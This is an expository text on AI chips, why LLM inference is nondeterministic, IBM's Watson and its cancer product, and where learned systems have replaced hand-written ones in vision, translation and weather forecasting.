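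In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech-recognition networks would double the computing its data centres had to provide. Meeting that demand with conventional CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google designed, built and deployed a chip for inference, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 15 months.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip whose core was a square of 256 by 256 units. Each unit multiplied two 8-bit numbers and added the product to a running total. The chip had about a dozen instructions, no caches and no branch prediction, and control circuits took up 2% of its area.

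Jouppi and colleagues measured Google's TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the company's inference work. On average it was about 15 to 30 times as fast as a server CPU and a GPU of the same period, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Results varied widely, from 1.2 times the CPU's speed on one network to 71 times on another. Google was measuring its own chip on its own workload. Part of the TPU's advantage came from a requirement that 99% of one application's responses arrive within 7 milliseconds. To meet it, the CPU and GPU had to use small batches, which limited them to 42% and 37% of their best throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its best.

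When running four of the six networks, the TPU already spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's performance.

A specialised chip is useful only if future software suits it. *How to Scale Your Model* points out how costly the TPU would have been if neural networks had not taken off, or had changed in some way it could not handle. Networks did change, and none of Google's six was a transformer, but transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. *Software 2.0* had argued that such a small set of operations would be simple to build into silicon, in either custom or brain-inspired chips, and the success of custom chips supports the claim about them.

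Chip designers also take advantage of the fact that neural networks can work with less precise numbers. Jouppi and colleagues reported that multiplying 8-bit integers could take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and that 8 bits were usually good enough for inference. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin chip does 33 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the traditional format for scientific simulation, and 4,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. For training, it does 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4. Shorter weights also take less time to read. At 8 bits each, the weights of the 8-billion-weight model would take up 8 GB, and the limit for one user would rise from 1,200 to 2,400 tokens a second. But rounding the weights changes the function that the network computes, so developers have to check that the network still works well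 enough.

### Constant running time and memory

*Software 2.0* lists constant running time and memory use among the benefits of learned systems. It argues that every pass through a network takes the same number of operations and that unintended infinite loops are almost impossible. The claim holds for its main example, an image-recognition network, because an image of a given size takes the same number of operations whether it shows a cat or random noise. Google's engineers benefited from this because the TPU's repeatable timing helped it meet the 7-millisecond limit.

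The computation and memory a language model needs for each pass depend on how much text came before. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, attention adds about 524,000 operations for each earlier token. That adds about 4 billion operations to the basic 16 billion after 8,192 tokens, and about 52 billion after 100,000. Over the same range, the cache grows from about 1 GB to 13 GB. Both the number of operations and the cache size are still easy to calculate in advance from the length of the text.

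The number of passes is much harder to predict. A model keeps generating until it produces a token that marks the end, so the passes run in a loop whose exit condition is learned. Prediction is hardest for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four small models the same problems under 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The software always chose the most probable token. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the length of one reasoning model's answer to the same problem varied across the set-ups with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, or nearly eight seconds at 1,200 tokens a second. The average standard deviation for a comparable model without long reasoning was 211 tokens.

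Infinite loops also occur. Two of the *K2-Horizon* models tended to repeat themselves, and the arithmetic would let a model do so forever. Developers therefore set a maximum length, just as they would set a time limit on any other program. Yuan and colleagues set it at 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models.

Agents are even less predictable. When a model calls a tool, it pauses while an ordinary program runs, such as a web search or a set of software tests. The result then goes into the text, so every later pass takes more computation. NVIDIA, which sells chips for running AI, claims that agent systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications.

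### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Most variation in a chatbot's answers is deliberate. The network produces a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the choice varies. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 0.5$. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but the answers Yuan and colleagues got at this setting still varied.

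The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The weighted sums in a network have thousands of terms, and a tiny difference can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one set-up but trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another. After the first different token, the model is continuing a different text, so the answers can become very different.

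*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that the order changes mainly because the batch size on a server changes. For speed, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user can control that. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation, that the order changes because of how parallel threads are scheduled on the GPU, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same every time.

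The lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the modified version took 42.

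LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and cut the average slowdown to about 34%. The deterministic mode worked only for dense models at the time, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Repeatable output also helps with reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the model's answers and another computes the updates. If the two round differently, training adjusts a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. When both programs produced exactly the same numbers, training ran smoothly without a correction.

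Fixing the order of addition does not guarantee the same answer on a different type of GPU or with a different version of the software. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, calculating with 32-bit numbers, helps there because smaller rounding errors rarely change which of two tokens ranks higher. On AIME'24, the accuracy of their most variable model had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit ones. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the 16-bit figure was only about 1 point. Neither remedy has become universal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) still describes prompts that produce different tokens when run alone and in a batch, and investigates whether further training can make these differences rarer.

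*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and treats variation between outputs as essential to these models. This is a reasonable objection to always choosing the top-scoring token, but a weak objection to removing rounding differences. LMSYS's version also works above temperature zero, where the user supplies a seed for the random draws. Different seeds give different answers, and reusing a seed reproduces the earlier answer.

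## Cognitive computing: IBM's Watson and the claim of a third era

In February 2011, an IBM computer system called Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM presented the victory as the start of a new era, in which computers would learn what to do instead of following instructions people had written. The company called this cognitive computing and for several years sold software under that name to companies and hospitals.

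### The three eras

In *Smart Machines* (2013), John Kelly, then the head of IBM Research, and the writer Steve Hamm divide the history of computing into three eras. In the tabulating era, from the nineteenth century into the 1940s, machines counted and added, for example in a census. In the programmable era, computers carry out steps that a person worked out in advance, in the form "if A, then B". In the cognitive era, systems would learn from data and from people, and would "in a sense, program themselves" to do new tasks.

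The sequence is older than the book. Wladawsky-Berger (2011) described a discussion that used it nine months after Watson's victory. Kelly says in the book's *Preface* that the vision grew out of an exercise in which he asked a handful of IBM scientists to look decades ahead.

Kelly later defined cognitive computing, in the Computing Research Association article *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, as "systems that learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". In his account, nobody programs these systems explicitly. They are probabilistic, unlike earlier deterministic systems, and produce hypotheses and recommendations. He called Watson the world's first cognitive system.

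Cognitive computing has never had an agreed definition, and IBM's lists of its features differ. A guide from IBM Redbooks, the company's technical publisher, names language processing, the weighing of hypotheses, and learning from outcomes. Kelly and Hamm add human-like senses and a new kind of hardware. None of these texts gives a test for whether a program is cognitive. Paul Graham's 2002 spam filter, which was a few pages of code, could fit parts of these descriptions because it learned from data, handled ordinary text and produced a probability.

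Kelly's contrast between deterministic and probabilistic systems also confuses how a program runs with what it calculates. A program can calculate a probability by a fixed procedure and get the same number from the same input every time, as Graham's filter did. The claim that nobody explicitly programs these systems is easier to check, because Watson's developers described in detail how they built it.

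### How Watson answered a question

A *Jeopardy!* contestant who buzzes in and answers wrongly loses as much money as a right answer earns, so a good player has to know when to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) therefore describes a system, called DeepQA, that attached a confidence to every possible answer. The "deep" referred to its analysis of language, not to deep learning.

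Watson began with question analysis, parsing the clue's grammar and looking for the focus, the part that the answer would replace. In the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Nixon, the focus is "He". Watson also looked for a word that gave the type of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver", but about 12% of clues have no such word. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different types, and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. This ruled out building a special database for each type. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

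For the rest, Watson searched text. The team had loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and a program had added related passages from the web, but Watson had no internet connection during the game. Several search engines ran at once, and other programs extracted names and titles from the results, producing several hundred candidate answers. The team aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for 85% of questions. Later steps could not recover a right answer that was missing from the candidates.

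Quick tests then cut the list to about 100. Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, adding it to the query to find passages that supported or contradicted it. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated the evidence. In the Nixon example, one scorer counted the words that the clue and the passage had in common, giving more credit for rare words. Another measured the longest similar stretches of text, such as the date. These two scorers rated Ford and Nixon almost equally because both names appear in the same sentence. A third scorer compared who did what to whom. The answer had to be the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so Ford scored lower.

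Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

### From scores to a confidence

Watson then had to turn hundreds of scores for each candidate into one number. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, explain that the final system used logistic regression:

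$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_0 + \sum_m \beta_m x_m\right)}}$$

Here $x_m$ are the candidate's scores, $\beta_m$ are the learned weights, and $\beta_0$ is a learned constant. The result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the answer is right.

The table applies the formula to Nixon and Ford with three scores instead of hundreds. All the numbers are illustrative, and $\beta_0$ is −4.

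| Score | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Similar stretches of text | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

For Nixon, the sum is $-4 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 3.6 = 1.5$, which gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. For Ford, it is $-4 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.8 = -1.3$, which gives 21%. If the third score were missing, the candidates would tie at 11%. The formula scores each candidate separately, so the confidences need not add up to 100%.

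The SpamAssassin perceptron does the same calculation on a smaller scale. The team trained Watson's version on about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* questions with known answers, which produced 5.7 million question-candidate pairs, each with 550 features. It ran in seven phases. Early phases discarded weak candidates, and another combined different names for the same thing, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy". Some kinds of question, such as puzzles and questions about dates, had their own weights. Gondek and colleagues found that a single round of plain logistic regression was only 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the full seven-phase version.

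Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in its top answer exceeded a threshold. David Ferrucci, who led the project, said in a talk that the threshold went up when Watson was ahead and down when it was behind (Gianchandani, 2011, *Watson's Lead Developer*).

### How well it worked

IBM already had a question-answering system that ranked among the best in research competitions. Ferrucci and colleagues spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. It answered 13% correctly. Even on the 5% where it was most confident, it was right only 47% of the time.

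The team decided that a serious contestant would have to answer about 70% of the questions, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than three seconds over each. By the end of 2008, Watson answered 70% of questions and got about 70% of those right, but answering a question took two hours on a single processor. By 2010, when it answered 70% of the questions, it got about 85% of those right. Slides by Ferrucci (2010), also titled *Building Watson*, give a response time of two to six seconds on 2,880 processor cores.

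For comparison, past winners of the show typically answered 40% to 50% of the questions and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, answered 62% and got 92% of those right. The winners knew more answers than they gave, since they could answer only after beating two other players to the buzzer.

Watson's televised win over Jennings and Brad Rutter is weaker evidence than these tests. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that a few games could not measure the system's ability reliably. Buzzer speed and betting strategy also affect who wins. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the best single figure, which is that Watson's first choice was right on 71.1% of 3,508 clues that neither the system nor its developers had seen.

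Watson's most famous mistake was answering "Toronto" in a final round on "U.S. Cities". According to Gianchandani, its confidence in Toronto was only 14%, against 11% for Chicago, the right answer, and 10% for Omaha. In an ordinary round it would not have answered, but the final round requires an answer. Although the mistake was embarrassing, Watson had correctly given its answer a low confidence.

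### What Watson learned and what people wrote

Brown and colleagues report that Watson's developers wrote more than 500,000 lines of Java. According to Ferrucci's slides, question processing alone used 6,000 rules. The table separates this work from what Watson got from data.

| Part of Watson | People wrote or chose | Watson got from data |
|---|---|---|
| Question analysis | Grammar rules, kinds of puzzle | Statistical detection of the answer's type |
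| Knowledge | Which sources to include | Facts and word patterns extracted from text |
| First filter | The quick tests | Their weights and the threshold |
| Evidence | The scoring programs | Statistics that some scorers used |
| Confidence | The phases and classes of question | The weights on all the scores |

Learning was essential to the last step. Nobody could have weighted 550 features by hand, and the developers retrained the weights whenever they changed a component. But the learned weights were useful only because people had written good scorers. When Brown and colleagues removed all the evidence scorers and kept the learned combination of earlier scores, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 50.0%. Removing any single scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the remaining scorers compensated for the loss.

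People also decided what Watson should get better at. They read its mistakes, estimated how many clues a repair might help, wrote a new component, and kept it if the whole system improved. Watson missed one clue about *Ivanhoe* because the clue contained both "his" and "her", and the system could not tell which one the question was about. The team found that such clues were rare and did not fix the problem. Ferrucci and colleagues counted more than 5,500 experiments in three years. This is a very systematic way to write software, and it resembles training in that the team used a score to choose which changes to keep, but people came up with the changes.

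Watson did not use a deep network to answer questions. Gondek and colleagues tried single-layer and multilayer neural networks, among other methods, but consistently got better results from logistic regression. Logistic regression also had few settings to adjust, which suited a team that retrained the system thousands of times without an expert tuning each run. Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* mentions a more complicated learned component, a nonlinear regression model that set some of the bets after training on millions of simulated games.

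IBM had good reason to say that Watson differed from a conventional expert system. In his slides, Ferrucci rejected large hand-crafted models as too slow, narrow and brittle, and nobody had entered the fact that Ford pardoned Nixon by hand. The team had also seen how a hand-written rule could fail. When Watson kept giving answers that were not months to questions about months, Ferrucci had his team restrict the answers to January through December. Watson then could not answer "Ramadan" to a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar.

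But Kelly's description of a system that nobody explicitly programs, and that learns from its own experience, fits very little of Watson. Watson did almost all of its learning before the game, from an answer key that people had prepared. The main exception was that it could use earlier clues in a category to infer what sort of answer was required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* more accurately describes a system that learned how far to rely on the outputs of many modules, which could be learned or hand-engineered. Watson was a large hand-programmed system with a small learned system at the end. Later language models fit Kelly's description far better, and Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* made a similar claim that neural networks were a new kind of programming.

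### Watson for Oncology

IBM's developers had reason to think their design would transfer to other subjects. On a different set of factual questions, from a research competition, it got about 35% right without changes and more than 60% after Ferrucci and colleagues spent a few weeks adapting and retraining it. The team had also begun work on medicine before the televised match. Ferrucci's slides describe a test on 188 questions from a quiz for doctors, such as "Skin rash associated with Lyme Disease".

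These questions are a lot like *Jeopardy!* clues because each has one short answer, which probably appears in a textbook. Choosing a treatment for a cancer patient is different because the facts are scattered through a medical record, several treatments may be reasonable, and doctors may not learn for years whether they chose well.

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. Kelly and Hamm had said that Watson could keep up with new medical knowledge, which no doctor could do. They reported that Larry Norton, an oncologist at the hospital who was helping to train Watson, believed it would offer wisdom as well as information.

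In September 2017, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported that the product fell far short of such expectations. Its recommendations came from training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and not from its own analysis of research or patient outcomes. Some doctors abroad complained that the advice reflected American practice. A Danish hospital dropped the system after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. STAT also found that IBM had published no studies of how the product affected doctors and patients.

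Other hospitals found closer agreement. In 2018, doctors at Manipal Hospitals in India reported that Watson's advice matched their own specialists' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement is a weak test of a medical product, though, because a system that always matches the specialists adds nothing to what they already know, and when the two differ, the comparison cannot show which is right.

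In July 2018, Ross and Swetlitz published a second report, based on internal IBM presentations from the previous year. According to these documents, the program was trained on few cases, most of them made up by doctors: 635 for lung cancer, the most for any type, and 106 for ovarian cancer. The presentations described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, the program suggested a drug combination for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although one of the drugs carried a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this was a test and did not involve a real patient.

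IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to customer feedback, with 11 software releases in a year, and had added national treatment guidelines. Kelly publicly defended it in August 2018, saying that about 230 hospitals and health organisations were using Watson's cancer tools.

A separate project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already stopped. The hospital had worked with IBM since 2012 on a system to advise on treatments, starting with leukaemia. University of Texas auditors found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the system but had not used it with patients. They criticised how the hospital had handled contracts and payments, but said they were not judging the technology. The hospital had also switched to a new electronic records system that was incompatible with the project's software. IBM maintained that the research had succeeded and that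 the hospital could have put the system into use.

IBM spent roughly $4 billion buying health-data companies for its Watson Health division. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for more than $1 billion, according to press reports. The business is now called Merative.

### Why the cancer product disappointed

The shortage of data explains much of the failure. Watson had learned to play *Jeopardy!* from 25,000 questions with undisputed answers. For kinds of question with few examples, Gondek and colleagues limited the system to roughly one feature for every ten training questions, because with more features it would fit chance patterns in the data. By that rule, 635 lung cancer cases would support about 63 features, and 106 ovarian cancer cases about ten. Watson for Oncology may have worked somewhat differently,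 but any method that learns from examples would have trouble with so few.

More cases of the same kind would have solved only part of the problem. The "right answer" to each case was the treatment that doctors at one hospital preferred, so even a system that learned perfectly would have reproduced that hospital's preferences, including those that did not suit Denmark. To learn which treatments work better, it would have needed records of outcomes for many real patients.

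The method was also poorly suited to the task. DeepQA found passages that contained an answer and checked how well they matched the question. Few passages state the best treatment for a 65-year-old with a particular tumour, three other illnesses and a record of bleeding. But a better method would not have made up for the missing data, and a hand-written rule excluding the drug for patients with serious bleeding could have caught the fault in the bleeding case.

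Marketing explains why hospitals expected so much of the program, though not why it gave bad advice. IBM's researchers had been careful. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that *Jeopardy!* did not cover every aspect of answering questions, and Murdock and Tesauro warned that it would be hard to measure whether a system could convince its users. But the company used the name Watson for both the quiz champion and a medical product trained in a very different way, so customers could easily assume that the medical product had the quiz champion's abilities.

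IBM still uses the Watson name, but it has largely dropped the word "cognitive" from its product names. In 2023 it introduced watsonx, a set of tools for building and running AI applications, which it described as an "AI and data platform". One of these tools, watsonx Orchestrate, is used to build and manage agents. The models behind these products, including IBM's own Granite language models, are deep neural networks.

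### Brain-inspired chips

IBM also used "cognitive computing" for a kind of hardware. Kelly and Hamm argued that conventional computers waste time and energy moving data between memory and processor. They wanted a design closer to the brain, with memory and processing together and many operations running at once. Watson ran many operations at once, but on conventional IBM servers.

A team at IBM under Dharmendra Modha built such a chip, called TrueNorth, and presented it in the journal *Science* in 2014. It had one million artificial neurons with 256 million connections between them, spread over 4,096 small cores, each with its own memory. The neurons communicated in spikes. Each one added up the spikes it received and sent its own when the total passed a threshold. A neuron that received no spikes used very little energy. The chip used 63 milliwatts, far less than a light bulb, while picking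 out people and vehicles in a video at 30 frames a second.

Researchers trained networks for TrueNorth on conventional computers and then loaded the weights onto the chip. The chip itself did not learn, despite its resemblance to a brain. At first it was unclear whether spiking chips could match the accuracy of ordinary deep networks. In 2016, IBM researchers adapted networks for image and speech recognition to TrueNorth. These networks came close to the best accuracy of the time and processed 1,200 to 2,600 images a second, using 25 to 275 milliwatts.

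Modha's team abandoned spikes in its next chip, NorthPole, which it presented in 2023. NorthPole does the same low-precision matrix arithmetic as other chips for neural networks, but it keeps all the weights in memory on the chip, next to the arithmetic units. This removes the delay of fetching weights from separate memory, which limits a GPU when it generates text for one user. In IBM's tests on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process.

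But each NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes. A language model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so IBM spread one over 16 chips. In a test published in 2024, the 16 chips produced 28,356 tokens a second, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user, and used 672 watts. In 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 chips that ran three copies of a model with 8 billion weights. Each user got a token every 2.8 milliseconds, and the rack used about 30 kilowatts in total. IBM made these measurements on its own prototypes, with models much smaller than the leading ones, and NorthPole cannot train a network.

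Other companies have continued to build chips that compute with spikes. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips. But IBM's best results on language models have come from a chip that resembles the brain only in keeping memory close to processing, and runs the same matrix multiplications as a GPU.

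## Where learned systems have replaced hand-written ones

Learning played only a small part in Watson, but it has taken over the central task in some other fields. Researchers have measured how hand-written and learned systems perform the same work in image recognition, translation, weather forecasting, database look-ups and chess, so the two can be compared fairly directly in these fields.

### Image recognition

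In the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, research teams received about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They then ran their programs on other photographs, whose labels the organisers had withheld. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, calls 2012 a turning point. That year's runner-up, a team called ISI, used Fisher vectors, a hand-designed method for turning a photograph into a list of numbers. Roughly, the program measured edges and textures in many small patches, then recorded how they differed from typical values. Only the last step, which weighted the numbers to choose a category, was learned from the labels. The winning team, SuperVision, trained a deep network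 that learned its own features from the pixels. This network, now usually called AlexNet, had eight layers and about 60 million weights. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for ISI.

Other teams soon switched to deep networks. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. The textbook gives about 5% for a trained human, a figure that comes largely from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the test photographs. "Superhuman" here therefore means better than Karpathy at an unusual task, since the categories included 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart.

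People still chose the categories and the architecture. They also wrote code that added shifted and mirrored copies of the training photographs, so that the network would learn to classify a dog the same way whether it faced left or right.

### Translation

The translation system that Google replaced in 2016 was already partly learned. Software had counted how phrases corresponded in millions of translated sentences to build a phrase table, which listed possible translations of each short phrase with their probabilities. People had designed the rest, including how the program cut a sentence into phrases, how far a phrase could move, and which scores it added up to choose a translation. Because the program worked phrase by phrase, it handled related words badly when they were far apart, as when the second half of a German verb comes at the end of the sentence.

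Google's new system used one large network to read the whole sentence and write the translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer translation errors on several popular language pairs, based on people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the network closed about 60% of the gap to the human score. The improvement is large, but the test used isolated, simple sentences, and Google was evaluating its own product.

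The engineers also had to write some corrections by hand. A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so every extra word lowers it, and the search was biased towards translations that were too short. The engineers added one formula to compensate for length and another to penalise translations that left parts of the original untranslated.

The networks of 2016 learned only to translate. General-purpose language models, which learn translation largely as a by-product of predicting text, have since overtaken many specialised systems. At the 2024 WMT contest, the main research competition in the field, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, in the top group for nine of the eleven language pairs. But Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, who reported the results that year, wrote in their subtitle that machine translation "is not solved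 yet". Languages with little text online remain harder to translate.

### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a hand-written system and a learned one side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) divides the atmosphere into a 9 km grid and repeatedly solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Scientists have written approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. The learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), contains no such equations. According to ECMWF (2025), it went into operation on 25 February 2025 with a grid spacing of 28 km.

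AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned weather model, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, the network learned to predict single six-hour steps, using weather data from 1979 to 2022. In the second, it learned to forecast up to 72 hours ahead from its own predictions. The two stages together took about three days.

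#### Skill and a hand-written repair

In the medium range, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of IFS, the physics model, on standard measures for the Northern Hemisphere in 2023. At the upper end, its six-day forecast was about as good as IFS's five-day forecast. For daily rainfall, the gain was about a day. AIFS was clearly better at predicting moderate rain, from 1 to 10 mm, but IFS was better above 10 mm, where AIFS predicted too few events.

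The loss function probably explains much of this weakness. ECMWF trained this version of AIFS to minimize squared error, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. If a sky is equally likely to be clear or overcast, the best forecast by that measure is half covered, even if half-covered skies are rare. Moldovan and colleagues found this fault in the cloud forecasts, which had too many intermediate values and too few clear or overcast skies.

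The earlier version of AIFS also made forecasts that were physically impossible. It sometimes predicted negative rain, or more convective rain (the kind that falls from rising warm air) than rain in total. The developers added a final relu step, which turns negative rainfall into zero, and a second rule for the convective part:

$$\text{convective rain} = \min(1, \max(0, c)) \times \text{total rain}$$

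Here $c$ is the network's raw output, which the rule limits to a fraction between 0 and 1. When the team retrained the new model without the limit on total rain, its rainfall forecasts were only about as good as the old version's. Most of the improvement had come from one piece of hand-written knowledge, that rain cannot be negative.

#### What a forecast costs

AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single GPU. ECMWF estimates that each forecast uses about 1,000 times less energy than a physics forecast. According to Chantry (2025), in *AI for the Earth System*, a physics forecast uses 180,000 of the centre's internal billing units and a learned one uses 0.3, a ratio of 600,000 to 1. The billing units are therefore a poor guide to energy use. Some of the saving comes from the learned model's coarser grid.

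None of these figures includes training. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) included training in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* and estimated that learned models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than a physics model over a year. Even the low end of this wide range is a large saving.

Producing the training data for AIFS took far more computing than training the model. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a version of its physics model. Chantry estimates that making ERA5 took 15 billion billing units of computing, as much as 83,000 physics forecasts, or 57 years' worth at four a day. Climate researchers and many others use ERA5 too, so not all of this computing should be attributed to AIFS, but a developer starting from nothing would have to do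 all of it.

#### Record-breaking weather

A learned weather model might do well on ordinary days but fail on the days that matter most, when the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data. The equations in a physics model apply to record-breaking weather in the same way as to ordinary weather.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model IFS. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 heat records. Across all days, the learned models mostly beat HRES, but on the records HRES beat all three at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors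 grew steadily with the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

Several groups have since argued that much of this result comes from how the study compared the models. Suppose the old record is 40°C and, on ten similar days, the temperature reaches 38°C nine times and 42°C once. A model trained to minimise squared error, as GraphCast was, should forecast the average, 38.4°C. That forecast never predicts a record and is 3.6 degrees too low on the day that breaks it. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on absolute error, which favours the median, here 38°C, and also misses the record. A forecast of 42°C every day would be exactly right on the record day but 4 degrees too high on the other nine, so a test that uses only record days favours exaggerated forecasts.

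Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also checked the cases in which a forecast, rather than the actual weather, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking depends heavily on the measure. HRES tended to score better when only actual records counted, while learned models generally scored better on measures that also counted false alarms. One of those measures has the opposite bias, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The differences came mainly from systematic over- or underprediction, much less from how well the forecasts separated risky days from safe ones.

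Systematic errors are the easiest to correct. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way and found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most information about extremes in most settings. However, the recalibration used the same data as the test, so the result shows how informative the forecasts could be after a correction that users could not have made at the time.

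An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together give the probability of each outcome, so forecasters don't have to choose between an average and a single guess. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022. It also tests the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely publish raw forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

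| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over raw IFS, three days ahead | Actual records for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
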